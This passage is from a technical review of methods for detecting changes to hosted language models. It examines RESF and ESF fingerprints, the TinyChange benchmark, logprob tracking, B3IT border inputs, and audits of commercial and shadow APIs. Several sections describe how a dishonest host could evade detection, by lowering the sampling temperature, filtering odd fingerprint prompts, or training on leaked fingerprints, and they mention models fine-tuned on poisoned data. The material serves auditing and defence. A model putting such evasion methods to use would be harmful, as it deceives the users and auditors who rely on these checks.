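Hu and colleagues report in their abstract that five fingerprints detect "minimal LoRA fine-tuning" up to 98.80% of the time. The number comes from an experiment in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on poisoned data and tested it at different stages of training. After 10 steps, one fingerprint detected the change 37.65% of the time and five detected it 98.80% of the time. They don't name the training method when they give these results, and their plot has separate curves for all three methods. They link the 98.80% to LoRA only in the abstract, introduction and conclusion.

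We also can't easily judge how minimal the update was, because Hu and colleagues don't report the LoRA rank, learning rate or batch size. A reasonable guess for the rank is 8, the default in their training software, LLaMA-Factory. Their plot stops at about 1,500 steps. If this covers the whole pass over 5,000 examples, each step used at least three examples, so ten steps would use 30 or more, about three of them poisoned.

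If the result is for LoRA, the rate for one fingerprint rose surprisingly little, from 37.65% after 10 steps to 42.25% at the end of training. When Chauvin and colleagues measured LoRA updates to a model of the same size, the distance from the original weights grew about 150-fold between step 16 and step 256. Perhaps some of the RESF fingerprints react to almost any change and the rest to almost none. Or the test may have partly detected a difference in how the software saved or loaded the trained copy. Testing a copy put through the same process with zero training steps would settle this, but Hu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

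Results for the same model were almost the same after a full pass of LoRA training on ordinary data, at 37.88% with one fingerprint and 98.78% with five. The headline figure is therefore typical of the team's results for LoRA on this model. Their evidence that it also holds for a very small LoRA update is much weaker.

### From one fingerprint to five

The simplest way to combine five fingerprints is to flag the model if any of them detects a change. Suppose each one detects a change 37.65% of the time, independently of the others. All five would miss it with probability 0.6235⁵, or 9.4%, so the set would detect it 90.6% of the time. The false-positive rate would also rise, from 1.52% for one fingerprint to 1 − 0.9848⁵, or 7.4%, for five. Hu and colleagues instead report a detection rate of 98.80%, and a false-positive rate on this model that falls to 0.54%.

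The table applies the same calculation to LoRA training on ordinary data, where the discrepancy also appears. The last column shows how many independent fingerprints this rule would need to detect 95% of the updates.

| Model | Detection with one | Expected with five | Reported with five | False positives with one | Expected with five | Reported with five | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
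| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.88% | 90.7% | 98.78% | 1.52% | 7.4% | 0.54% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.05% | 90.1% | 98.07% | 0.63% | 3.1% | 0.33% | 7 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 64.12% | 99.4% | 99.99% | 0.68% | 3.4% | 0.46% | 3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 39.47% | 91.9% | 99.04% | 0.77% | 3.8% | 0.44% | 6 |
| Mistral-v3-7B | 32.01% | 85.5% | 97.78% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 0.01% | 8 |

The false-positive rates alone rule out the any-alarm rule with unchanged thresholds. Under that rule, an extra fingerprint can only add alarms, so a set of five must flag an unchanged model at least as often as one fingerprint does, even if the fingerprints aren't independent. Hu and colleagues could have used stricter thresholds for sets of five, but then each fingerprint would also have detected fewer altered models.

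The extra detection is also unlikely to come from fingerprints that happen to detect what others in the set miss. Carefully chosen sets could do this, but Hu and colleagues drew theirs at random. If 37.65% of tests with single fingerprints from a pool of 100 detect a change, at most about 91% of random sets of five can detect it under the any-alarm rule. That limit assumes the best case, in which each fingerprint either always or never detects the change.

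Requiring more than one alarm would reduce false positives but detect far fewer changes. If the fingerprints are independent, requiring two alarms out of five would give a false-positive rate of about 0.2% and detect only 62% of changes. Requiring three would detect 28%.

A better explanation is that the test pools the evidence before making a decision. For example, it could add the five chi-square statistics and compare the total with a single threshold. Five signals that are each too weak to trigger a detection alone could then exceed the threshold together. Random fluctuations would partly cancel out, so pooling can both raise the detection rate and lower the false-positive rate.

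The bell-curve model from the theory section gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If one fingerprint detects a change 37.65% of the time with 1.52% false positives, the curves for the original and altered models are about 1.85 standard deviations apart. Pooling five equally sensitive fingerprints multiplies this separation by √5, to 4.14. With the threshold set for 0.54% false positives, the detection rate would be about 94%, which is closer to the 98.80% that Hu and colleagues report but still leaves five times as many misses. The calculation is also generous, because it assumes the tester knows how the update changes the probabilities.

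Five fingerprints may also use up to 500 requests instead of 100. An unchanged model will usually use all of them because nothing stops the test early. Without a test of one fingerprint sent 500 times, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using different prompts. More requests would help a fingerprint whose signal is hidden by sampling noise, but not one that the update doesn't affect.

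Sending 500 requests with 20-token prompts and one-token answers costs little, since they use 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens in total. A cautious user could apply the any-alarm rule with the number of fingerprints in the last column of the table. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, though, seven fingerprints with a false-alarm rate of 1.52% each would together produce false alarms about 10% of the time, so the rule would need stricter thresholds and more fingerprints.

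### What the search contributes

Hu and colleagues compared RESF with three baselines on Qwen2.5-0.5B. NSS (non-sensitive samples) applies RESF's statistical test to unoptimised prompts. SSF, the sensitive-sample method of He, Zhang and Lee, and PublicCheck, which uses inputs near the boundary between two labels, were both designed for image classifiers. Hu and colleagues adapted them to language models by treating the most likely token at a fixed position as the model's label. The table also includes versions of RESF that use only one part of the search objective, and versions that read more output tokens. All the rates are for one fingerprint and poisoned training data.

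| Method | All weights | Last three layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PublicCheck | 11.13% | 14.23% | 12.14% |
| SSF | 15.38% | 13.13% | 12.10% |
| NSS | 23.74% | 15.32% | 14.24% |
| RESF, low entropy only | 42.85% | 35.16% | 16.13% |
| RESF, sensitivity only | 64.28% | 50.13% | 28.57% |
| RESF, full objective | 89.40% | 62.12% | 42.25% |
| RESF, two output tokens | 93.24% | 78.61% | 56.23% |
| RESF, three output tokens | 95.57% | 86.23% | 68.87% |

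NSS is the most useful comparison because it keeps the same test and changes only the prompts. Optimising the prompts raised the LoRA detection rate from 14.24% to 42.25%. If the any-alarm rule applied and the prompts were independent, detecting 90% of these updates would take 5 optimised prompts or 15 ordinary ones. An outsider without the weights can't run the search, but could partly compensate by using more ordinary prompts, which would also cause more false alarms.

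Lowering the entropy alone gives a LoRA detection rate of 16.13%, only about two percentage points above NSS, although it improves detection by 19 points when all the weights are trained. The sensitivity term alone raises the LoRA rate to 28.57%, about double that of NSS, and using both terms adds another 14 points.

The comparison with SSF and PublicCheck is less convincing. Hu and colleagues write that random answers gave these methods high false-positive rates, but don't report them. A method that often flags unchanged models would normally flag altered ones often too, yet these two flagged only 11% to 15% of the altered models. The table also lacks false-positive rates for the versions of RESF, so some of the differences could come from how readily each test flags a model.

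Reading three tokens instead of one raised LoRA detection from 42.25% to 68.87%. Three independent tests with the one-token rate would reach 80.7%, so the later tokens either repeat some of the first token's evidence or provide less evidence when answers start differently. This is expected for tokens that share a prompt. The result for five fingerprints stands out more by comparison, because it exceeded the prediction for independent tests.

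### When the host samples differently

RESF fits the temperature as part of its test because a change of temperature can be mistaken for a change of model. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for 41 models using numerical summaries of their answers to shared prompts. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed these summaries slightly more than switching to another model in the same family did on average.

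RESF detects fewer changes when the host lowers the temperature. With five fingerprints at a temperature of 0.1, Hu and colleagues detected more than 84.73% of the poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so they may have missed up to about 15%, compared with close to zero at 0.7. A host could therefore hide some updates by lowering the temperature, although its users would notice that the answers vary less.

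High temperatures cause the opposite problem. The false-positive rate rose from 0.03% at temperature 0.1 to 1.53% at 0.7 and 2.12% at 1.0. That increase is manageable for a one-off check. The team didn't test temperatures above 1.0.

Other sampling settings made less difference. LoRA detection with one fingerprint stayed between 39.92% and 42.25% when the team varied nucleus sampling between 70% and 99% of the total probability. It fell from 45.12% when the host could sample from 20 tokens to 37.88% when it could sample from 100. If each rate comes from about 66 tests, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

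### ESF and its results

The same team's earlier method, ESF, detected LoRA fine-tuning better than RESF with one fingerprint, at least in the reported results. ESF checks only whether each answer is among the original model's 50 most likely tokens. Bai and colleagues tested it on the same model families, also using 5,000 Alpaca examples and LLaMA-Factory. They trained 10 altered models for each type of change, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and one example per step. They don't give the LoRA rank. The table compares the two methods for LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary data.

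| Model | RESF, one | ESF, one | RESF, five | ESF, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.88% | 69.4% | 98.78% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.05% | 56.2% | 98.07% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 64.12% | 65.6% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 39.47% | 80.0% | 99.04% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.01% | 64.2% | 97.78% | 100% |

ESF detected 62.8% to 86.6% of the models fine-tuned with LoRA on poisoned data when it used one fingerprint, and at least 99.8% when it used five. Across all types of training and compression, its lowest detection rate with five fingerprints was 99.2%, for 8-bit compression of Mistral.

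ESF also appears to need far fewer requests. Bai and colleagues describe sending each fingerprint once, so five fingerprints take five requests instead of up to 500. LoRA triggers an alarm on one request 69.4% of the time, so the altered Qwen2.5-0.5B must give, on average, about 69% of its probability to tokens outside the original's top 50. That is a very large shift for a fine-tune that should barely affect ordinary answers, and it may reflect how unstable the model's predictions are on strings of nonsense tokens.

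The two sets of results aren't a controlled comparison. The RESF learning rate is unknown, and the LoRA updates in the ESF experiments may have been larger. Bai and colleagues also kept only the most sensitive fifth of their candidate prompts, while Hu and colleagues drew from all 100 of theirs. The RESF paper doesn't include ESF among its baselines, although the two teams share lead authors.

ESF can raise false alarms when the host samples from many tokens, a weakness that RESF was designed to reduce. When Bai and colleagues let the host sample from 100 tokens instead of 50 or fewer, one fingerprint flagged the unchanged model 11.2% of the time. The original model must therefore spread its answers over many tokens on these prompts, because ESF's search doesn't penalise high entropy. A host that samples from the whole vocabulary could cause even more false alarms.

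Bai and colleagues report that the false-positive rate fell from 11.2% with one fingerprint to 2.8% with five, but the any-alarm rule they say they use would raise it to about 45% if the five fingerprints were independent. They pick the first fingerprint of each set at random, just as in the single-fingerprint test, so under this rule the rate for five could be below 11.2% only by chance. If they ran 500 tests, as they did for detection, the rates would correspond to 56 false alarms with one fingerprint and 14 with five, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The RESF results have the same unexplained pattern.

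ESF has a good explanation for its high detection rates with several fingerprints. It picks prompts whose h vectors, the inputs to the final layer, are far apart. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B after poisoned training of the last three layers, one fingerprint detected 47.6% of the changes. Two fingerprints would detect 72.5% if their detections were independent. Random pairs detected only 61.6%, probably because some altered models triggered many fingerprints and others very few. Pairs chosen to have h vectors far apart detected 88.2%.

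This makes the RESF results with five fingerprints harder to explain. Hu and colleagues drew their sets at random, and random pairs did worse than independent ones in the ESF experiment. An owner with a pool of RESF fingerprints could probably improve detection by choosing a varied set, but nobody has reported trying it.

ESF's computational shortcut reduces accuracy somewhat. When Bai and colleagues optimised the gradient of the whole network instead, the detection rate with one fingerprint rose by between 2 and 15 percentage points, depending on the model. With five fingerprints, the difference was at most 0.4 points. They ran this comparison only for poisoned training of the last three layers, not for LoRA.

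### Fingerprints that a host can recognise

A dishonest host could look for fingerprint prompts and answer them with the original model. Optimised prompts are easy to spot because they look like random tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 20-token passages of Alpaca text have an average perplexity of about 20. Hu and colleagues report an average of 5,729 for RESF fingerprints, and Bai and colleagues report 5.6 million for ESF fingerprints.

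Both teams tried to disguise their prompts. Hu and colleagues split each fingerprint into four pieces, spread them through 100 tokens of ordinary text and optimised the pieces together, which reduced perplexity to 32. They write that the fingerprints still work, but give no detection rate. Bai and colleagues started from ordinary text and penalised changes to its meaning during the search. This reduced perplexity to 66, but also lowered detection to 27.6% with one fingerprint and 93.4% with five. A tester may therefore need more than five fingerprints if the host filters odd prompts.

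The host could also train the altered model to answer known fingerprints correctly. Bai and colleagues simulated this by leaking half of their pool to the attacker. Detection with a single leaked fingerprint dropped to zero as training went on, while the secret fingerprints lost only a little detection power. Fingerprints would be useless against such a host if a third party published them all, so it should release a few at a time and retire them after use.

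### Independent evidence

No independent team appears to have repeated the RESF or ESF experiments. Bai and Hu share first authorship of both papers, so the papers' agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Later researchers have cited the methods without running them. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) describe ESF as limited to known models because it needs access to their internals, and compare their own detector with other methods. *DistDNA*, which tries to identify a model from a list of 115, includes ESF in a table of features but uses two other baselines in its experiments. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026), which tries to find which model another was derived from, cites ESF but reproduces four other methods. Neither of these two tasks requires a tamper detector, so the absence of ESF from the experiments doesn't suggest that anyone tried it and found that it failed.

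The RESF experiments would be hard to repeat exactly without the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the weight λ on the entropy penalty and the rule for combining five fingerprints. A new experiment could avoid most of these gaps by training LoRA updates at several ranks and learning rates, and by applying one stated combination rule to both the altered and the unchanged models.

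## Benchmarks of graded changes: how accuracy falls

Hu and colleagues mostly tested RESF on models that had finished a full training run, so their results show little about how detection worsens as updates get smaller. Chauvin and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this, TinyChange, in their paper on logprob tracking. It turns one model into a series of altered copies, ranging from barely changed to ruined. The best detectors can often tell the original from a copy that has had a single step of full fine-tuning. All of them perform poorly on the benchmark's LoRA updates, but those updates are much smaller than the ones a typical LoRA run would produce.

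### The altered copies

TinyChange makes 58 variants of each model, in five series. Within a series, each change is twice as large as the one before.

| Series | Smallest change | Largest change | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| Setting the smallest weights to zero | 1 weight in 1,024 | all weights | 11 |
| Setting random weights to zero | 1 weight in 1,024 | all weights | 11 |
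| Adding random noise to every weight | standard deviation 0.00003 | standard deviation 1 | 16 |

Training uses one example per step, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices only, the same settings used for the weight distances in the theory section. Because every LoRA variant has the same rank, the benchmark can show how detection depends on the number of steps but not on rank.

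Chauvin and colleagues chose training text that would make the fine-tuned variants hard to detect, because they expect most changes to commercial models to be subtle. The text comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and they kept only conversations with a single question answered by GPT-4. Many chat models already write similar text, so training on it shouldn't change their answers much. A LoRA update trained on backdoors or medical records might be easier to detect after the same number of steps.

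The LT paper applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. In the later paper on B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues used nine models of up to 9 billion parameters and added both larger and smaller changes. Both kinds of fine-tuning ran for up to 4,096 steps, and the lightest pruning removed about one weight in a million.

### Reading logprobs

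Logprob tracking (LT) sends the letter "x" and asks for one output token along with the logprobs of the most likely tokens. In the LT paper, each test compares ten such requests to the original model with ten to the model under suspicion. Some tokens appear in one list and not in another, because the API returns only the top few. LT fills each gap with the lowest logprob in that list, since the missing token's logprob can't be higher. It then averages each token's logprob over the ten requests and calculates

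S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared.

A permutation test shows whether S is unusually large. The tester pools the 20 lists, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the real split is like a random one, so random splits should often give an S at least as large. If almost none of them do, the tester raises an alarm.

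LT is sensitive because it reads the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from sampled answers. In an earlier section, it took about 5,350 text-only requests to detect an update that raised the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 52%. That update raises the logprob of "Yes" by 0.039. If server noise made the logprob vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 from one request to the next, the difference between two averages of ten requests each would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The shift would be nearly nine times that.

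Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens. The longest had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest, so they used the prompt "x" throughout. They didn't try prompts optimised for sensitivity, so a gradient search like RESF's might still improve LT.

### Whole answers and algebra questions

Model Equality Testing (MET), which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, compares passages of text. In the LT paper's version, the tester sends 25 prompts ten times each at temperature 1 and keeps up to 50 tokens of every answer. The Hamming distance between two answers is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. MET converts this into a similarity score k and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

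MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the original model, b and b′ are answers from the model under test, and E is the average over pairs. If the two models are the same, one answer from each is on average as similar as two answers from the same model, so the result is close to zero.

MET needs no logprobs and can detect a change that appears only later in an answer. But two answers from the same model at temperature 1 often diverge within a few words. An extra word in one also shifts everything after it, so most later positions differ even if the wording is similar. That much variation can easily hide a small change in the model.

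The third detector, MMLU-ALG, uses 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from the MMLU test. The tester asks each question ten times at temperature 0.1, marks the answers right or wrong, and averages the absolute change in each question's accuracy over the 100 questions. This scoring misses switches from one wrong answer to another. However, a model that is bad at algebra may give two answer letters nearly equal probability on many questions. At such a low temperature, those questions would behave much like border inputs, which could explain why the method detects small changes better than expected from such simple scoring.

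### Finding border inputs by sampling

To find border inputs, a B3IT tester sends very short prompts, usually a single token from the model's vocabulary, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. In the benchmark by Chauvin and colleagues, 20,000 prompts per model yielded 105 to 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 5.9%. At those rates, a tester who needs only five would have to send roughly 250 to 2,900 requests.

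They chose three queries per prompt to minimise the expected number of requests for each border input found. If a fraction f of the prompts are even ties, finding each tie takes an expected 4/f requests with two queries per prompt and 4/f − 2/3 with three. Four queries are better only if more than 75% of prompts are ties. When f is 2%, each tie needs about 200 requests with two queries, 199 with three and 227 with four, so three queries save almost no requests over two. However, three queries find 75% of the ties in a given list of prompts, compared with 50% for two.

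A host with deterministic arithmetic would always return the same answer to a given prompt, so the tester would have to raise the temperature to find border inputs. For the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues created the necessary variation by mixing their queries with unrelated requests. One model, OLMo-2-7B, began every answer with the same token, so they used its second token instead.

B3IT records 50 reference answers for each of the tester's five border inputs, and every later check sends each input three times. The rule in the paper's theory raises an alarm if any token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. That rule is unsuitable for such short checks because an unchanged model that is equally likely to return either of two tokens gives three identical answers 25% of the time. At least one of the five inputs would therefore raise a false alarm in 76% of checks.

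For the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues instead used a score with an adjustable threshold. The score is the total variation distance between the reference answers and the new ones, averaged over the five prompts. When a prompt's reference answers are split evenly between two options, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average therefore depends on how many of the five prompts return three identical answers.

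The table shows how well this score should work when an update completely breaks some of the ties and leaves the rest unchanged. The figures are calculations, not benchmark results, and assume that every original tie is even. In the last column, an alarm means that at least four of the five prompts each give three identical answers, which happens 1.6% of the time with an unchanged model.

| Ties broken, out of five | AUC | Detection rate at 1.6% false positives |
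|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 100% |

A tester who needs few false alarms would do better to send each prompt ten times and raise an alarm if any one prompt gives ten identical answers. An evenly tied prompt does this by chance only once in 512 checks, so the false-positive rate across the five prompts would be about 1%. Each check would take 50 requests instead of 15. Uneven ties would still cause false alarms, because a prompt that splits 80% to 20% gives ten identical answers about 11% of the time.

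### Scores over all changes

The LT paper reports these results, averaged over all five series and all five models. The token counts cover both sides of a comparison, with ten requests per prompt to each model.

| Detector | AUC | 95% interval | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
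| MET | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

LT had the highest score, at about a thousandth of the cost of MET. Its lead over MMLU-ALG is small and the intervals overlap, partly because there are only five models. The difference is much clearer for pruning. Chauvin and colleagues looked for the smallest change each method could detect with an AUC of at least 0.9. MET reached that AUC only when half the weights were removed, and MMLU-ALG only when one in 16 were. LT still reached it at one in 1,024, the lightest pruning they tried.

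The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and are too low to cover a complete test every hour. Dividing them by the token prices gives only one request per prompt per hour, so LT would take ten hours to collect ten new answers. Ten requests per prompt every hour would cost about $1.40 a year for LT and $1,460 for MET.

B3IT costs about one and a half times as much as LT when both methods run a full check each hour. Chauvin and colleagues put B3IT's cost at $2.20 a year, which covers all 15 requests in every hourly check. That is sixteen times LT's $0.14, but the LT figure doesn't cover a full check each hour. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes B3IT as "a bit more expensive" than LT, which fits the comparison of full checks.

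B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at that price, and no other text-only detector reached 0.9 at any price tested. The closest was a version of MET run at temperature zero, which scored 0.61 for $2.20 a year and 0.88 for $67. MET scored much lower in the LT paper, but those runs used temperature 1, different models and a different mix of changes. The method can therefore probably do better than it does with its original settings.

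The B3IT paper also compares using more prompts with repeating the same prompt more often, which the RESF experiments do not. Five border inputs sent ten times each detected changes better than one sent 50 times. This fits the theory if an update breaks some ties but not others.

B3IT detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. In the table of broken ties, that AUC corresponds to an update that breaks two of the five ties. A tester with a false-positive rate of 1.6% would catch such an update only 16% of the time. The real detection rate could be higher or lower, because 0.87 is an average over nine models and B3IT may have worked almost perfectly on some and poorly on others.

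### How many LoRA steps

None of these scores is for LoRA, which both papers plot as a separate series without giving numbers. In the LT paper, Chauvin and colleagues write that LoRA is "challenging to detect for all methods", and it is the only kind of change for which they don't claim that LT clearly outperforms the others.

Only 10 of the 58 variants use LoRA, so the overall averages are compatible with very poor results on LoRA. If LT had detected the other 48 perfectly, its average AUC on LoRA would be 0.51, barely better than guessing. If it had averaged 0.96 on the others, its LoRA average would be 0.70. Variants that any detector should catch, such as a model with all its weights set to zero, also raise the overall average.

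B3IT's overall score is even less informative about LoRA detection. If the second benchmark used every power of two within its ranges, 13 of its 99 variants were LoRA variants. B3IT could have performed at chance on all 13 and still averaged 0.9 by scoring 0.96 on the rest.

Measured by weight distance, 256 LoRA steps roughly matched one step of full fine-tuning, which LT and B3IT can often detect. If distance were a reliable guide, both methods would start to be useful at around 256 LoRA steps. MET and MMLU-ALG would need more steps, because they did badly on full fine-tuning in the B3IT paper. Eight of the ten LoRA variants in the original benchmark had fewer than 256 steps, so it isn't surprising that every method did poorly on the series.

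This estimate could be far off, because it comes from one small model and ignores the direction of the update. A trained LoRA update might change the answer to "x" more than one full fine-tuning step does, or it might hardly change it at all.

The number of steps also means little without the learning rate. If the distance the weights move is proportional to the learning rate, a run at the more usual LoRA rate of 10⁻⁴ would move them as far in about 20 steps as the benchmark's LoRA variants do in 256. An ordinary LoRA fine-tune of a thousand steps or more would then be well beyond the hardest part of the benchmark's scale, and LT and B3IT would have a good chance of detecting it. This too is an extrapolation, because Chauvin and colleagues didn't test higher learning rates.

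The most useful addition to TinyChange for detecting ordinary LoRA fine-tuning would be a LoRA series at 10⁻⁴. A series with different ranks would also help, especially if the number of steps and the α/r scaling stayed the same. Without one, the benchmark can't show whether a rank-1 update is harder to detect than a rank-64 update.

### Five border inputs and five fingerprints

RESF and B3IT both use five prompts, but they differ in which stages take the most work. The table gives the number of requests in each method's main settings. For the three other detectors, it uses the settings from the B3IT paper, which took 50 reference answers per prompt instead of ten.

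| Method | Prompts | Requests to record the original | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESF | 5 | 0 | up to 500 |
| B3IT | 5 | 250, plus the search | 15 |
| LT | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| MET | 25 | 1,250 | 250 |
| MMLU-ALG | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

A model owner using RESF can get the original model's exact probabilities from its weights, without sending any requests. A tester using B3IT has to collect the reference answers while the API still serves the original model. If the tester only becomes suspicious after the change, there is nothing to compare the new answers with, unless another host serves a trusted copy.

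B3IT uses fewer requests per check than RESF, so with hourly checks it soon makes up for the requests spent on its initial search. Even if preparation takes 3,150 requests, B3IT would have sent fewer in total than RESF after seven checks, assuming RESF uses all 500 each time. For a single check before a purchase, an owner's five RESF fingerprints would need fewer requests in total than B3IT on a model where border inputs are rare.

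Chauvin and colleagues chose five prompts and three queries as a compromise between accuracy and cost after comparing many combinations on the benchmark. Several other combinations also did well, so five isn't a minimum in either case. A tester could need a different number for LoRA, because the comparison wasn't specific to it.

### Why the scores don't compare with RESF's

B3IT, with an AUC of 0.9, and RESF, with a 38% detection rate using one fingerprint on Qwen2.5-0.5B, could be equally good detectors, although B3IT's figure looks far better. RESF's 38% came with 1.5% false positives, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.9 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, RESF's detection rate with five fingerprints would correspond to an AUC above 0.99.

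Even if the papers used the same metric, their results would describe updates of very different sizes. The learning rate in the RESF experiments is unknown, but for ESF it was 10⁻⁵, with one example per step. If Bai and colleagues made a single pass over their 5,000 examples, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps was about 100 times that of the longest LoRA run in the original TinyChange, and 12 times that of the longest in the B3IT paper. This product is only a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, but a gap of this size could easily matter more than any difference between the detectors.

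The overall B3IT score covers noise, pruning and full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, while the RESF rate is for LoRA alone. Only RESF needs access to the weights, and only B3IT needs a host that applies a temperature of zero.

A limited search found no study that runs RESF and B3IT on the same LoRA models, and the B3IT paper doesn't mention RESF.

The comparison would be fairly easy to run, because both teams used versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, and the code that generates the TinyChange variants is public. A fair test would give both methods the same number of requests, instead of 15 for B3IT and 500 for RESF. It would then report their detection rates at the same false-positive rate for each number of LoRA steps.

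## Monitoring of deployed services

Unlike researchers in a controlled experiment, outsiders monitoring a commercial service rarely know which models have changed, so they can seldom check whether an alarm is right. Chauvin and colleagues have run both of their detectors on commercial services and flagged dozens of suspected changes. They matched only one of these directly to a public announcement, and in that case the host had replaced the whole model. Nobody has shown that any of the others was a LoRA update.

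### Hourly logprob tracking

In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) over more than four months. They didn't track every endpoint for the whole period, so the total monitoring time was 42.8 endpoint-years. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
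|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 42.8 | 189 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. But OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, had only one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring, compared with about eight expected at the average rate.

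Chauvin and colleagues could not check whether an alarm was correct, so they set a high threshold. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. They raised an alarm only if S, the average absolute change in the tokens' logprobs, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of 2.7. An update that raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 52% changes its logprob by only 0.039. The live version of LT therefore missed many changes that the benchmark version could detect, probably including most small LoRA updates. It could also miss a large change that a provider introduced gradually. Over a ten-day rollout, each day-to-day comparison would pick up only about a tenth of the change.

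Some alarms probably had causes other than a change in the weights. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

In June and July 2025, they asked some of the providers about suspected changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's reply makes real changes there more plausible, but doesn't show whether they affected the weights.

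### Daily checks with border inputs

To test B3IT on live services, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints for border inputs and monitored 53 of them for 23 days, a period that included late January 2026. Once a day, they sent each endpoint up to five border inputs, three times each, and measured how far the answers were from the stored ones. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

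One of the eight alarms matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Two more alarms were for DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap. They do not explain the remaining five alarms.

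The four-day rule makes false alarms from sampling very unlikely, but it detects large changes more readily than small ones. If a small LoRA update broke all five ties, so that each prompt always returned one of its two original answers, the average distance would be about 0.5, which is at the threshold. If it broke only three, the average would be about 0.4 and there would be no alarm. A replacement model can give answers that the original never gave, which push the distance towards 1.

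B3IT detected eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times LT's rate. But eight is a small number, and the two studies covered different endpoints at different times, so this doesn't show that B3IT is more sensitive than LT in practice.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Monitoring can't expose a host that has served an altered model from the first day. To detect that, the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used MET to make this comparison for 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from the trusted copy's.

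*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that offer cheaper access to commercial models or access from places the official services don't cover. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of the 24 endpoints tested failed the audit's identity check. One service that claimed to offer GPT-5 was running GLM-4-9B. The auditors didn't contact the providers, because the providers might then have altered the endpoints.

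A difference from the reference doesn't prove that the host changed the model. Wang and colleagues tested five small open-weight models with unchanged weights but an added system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. They tried each model with a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. MET raised a false alarm in 10 of the 15 tests, including three of the five that added only a space.

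Wang and colleagues compared token counts on 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% did not match the model's official chat template, the standard markup around each message. Hidden prompts or altered templates could therefore explain many of the 11 Llama alarms.

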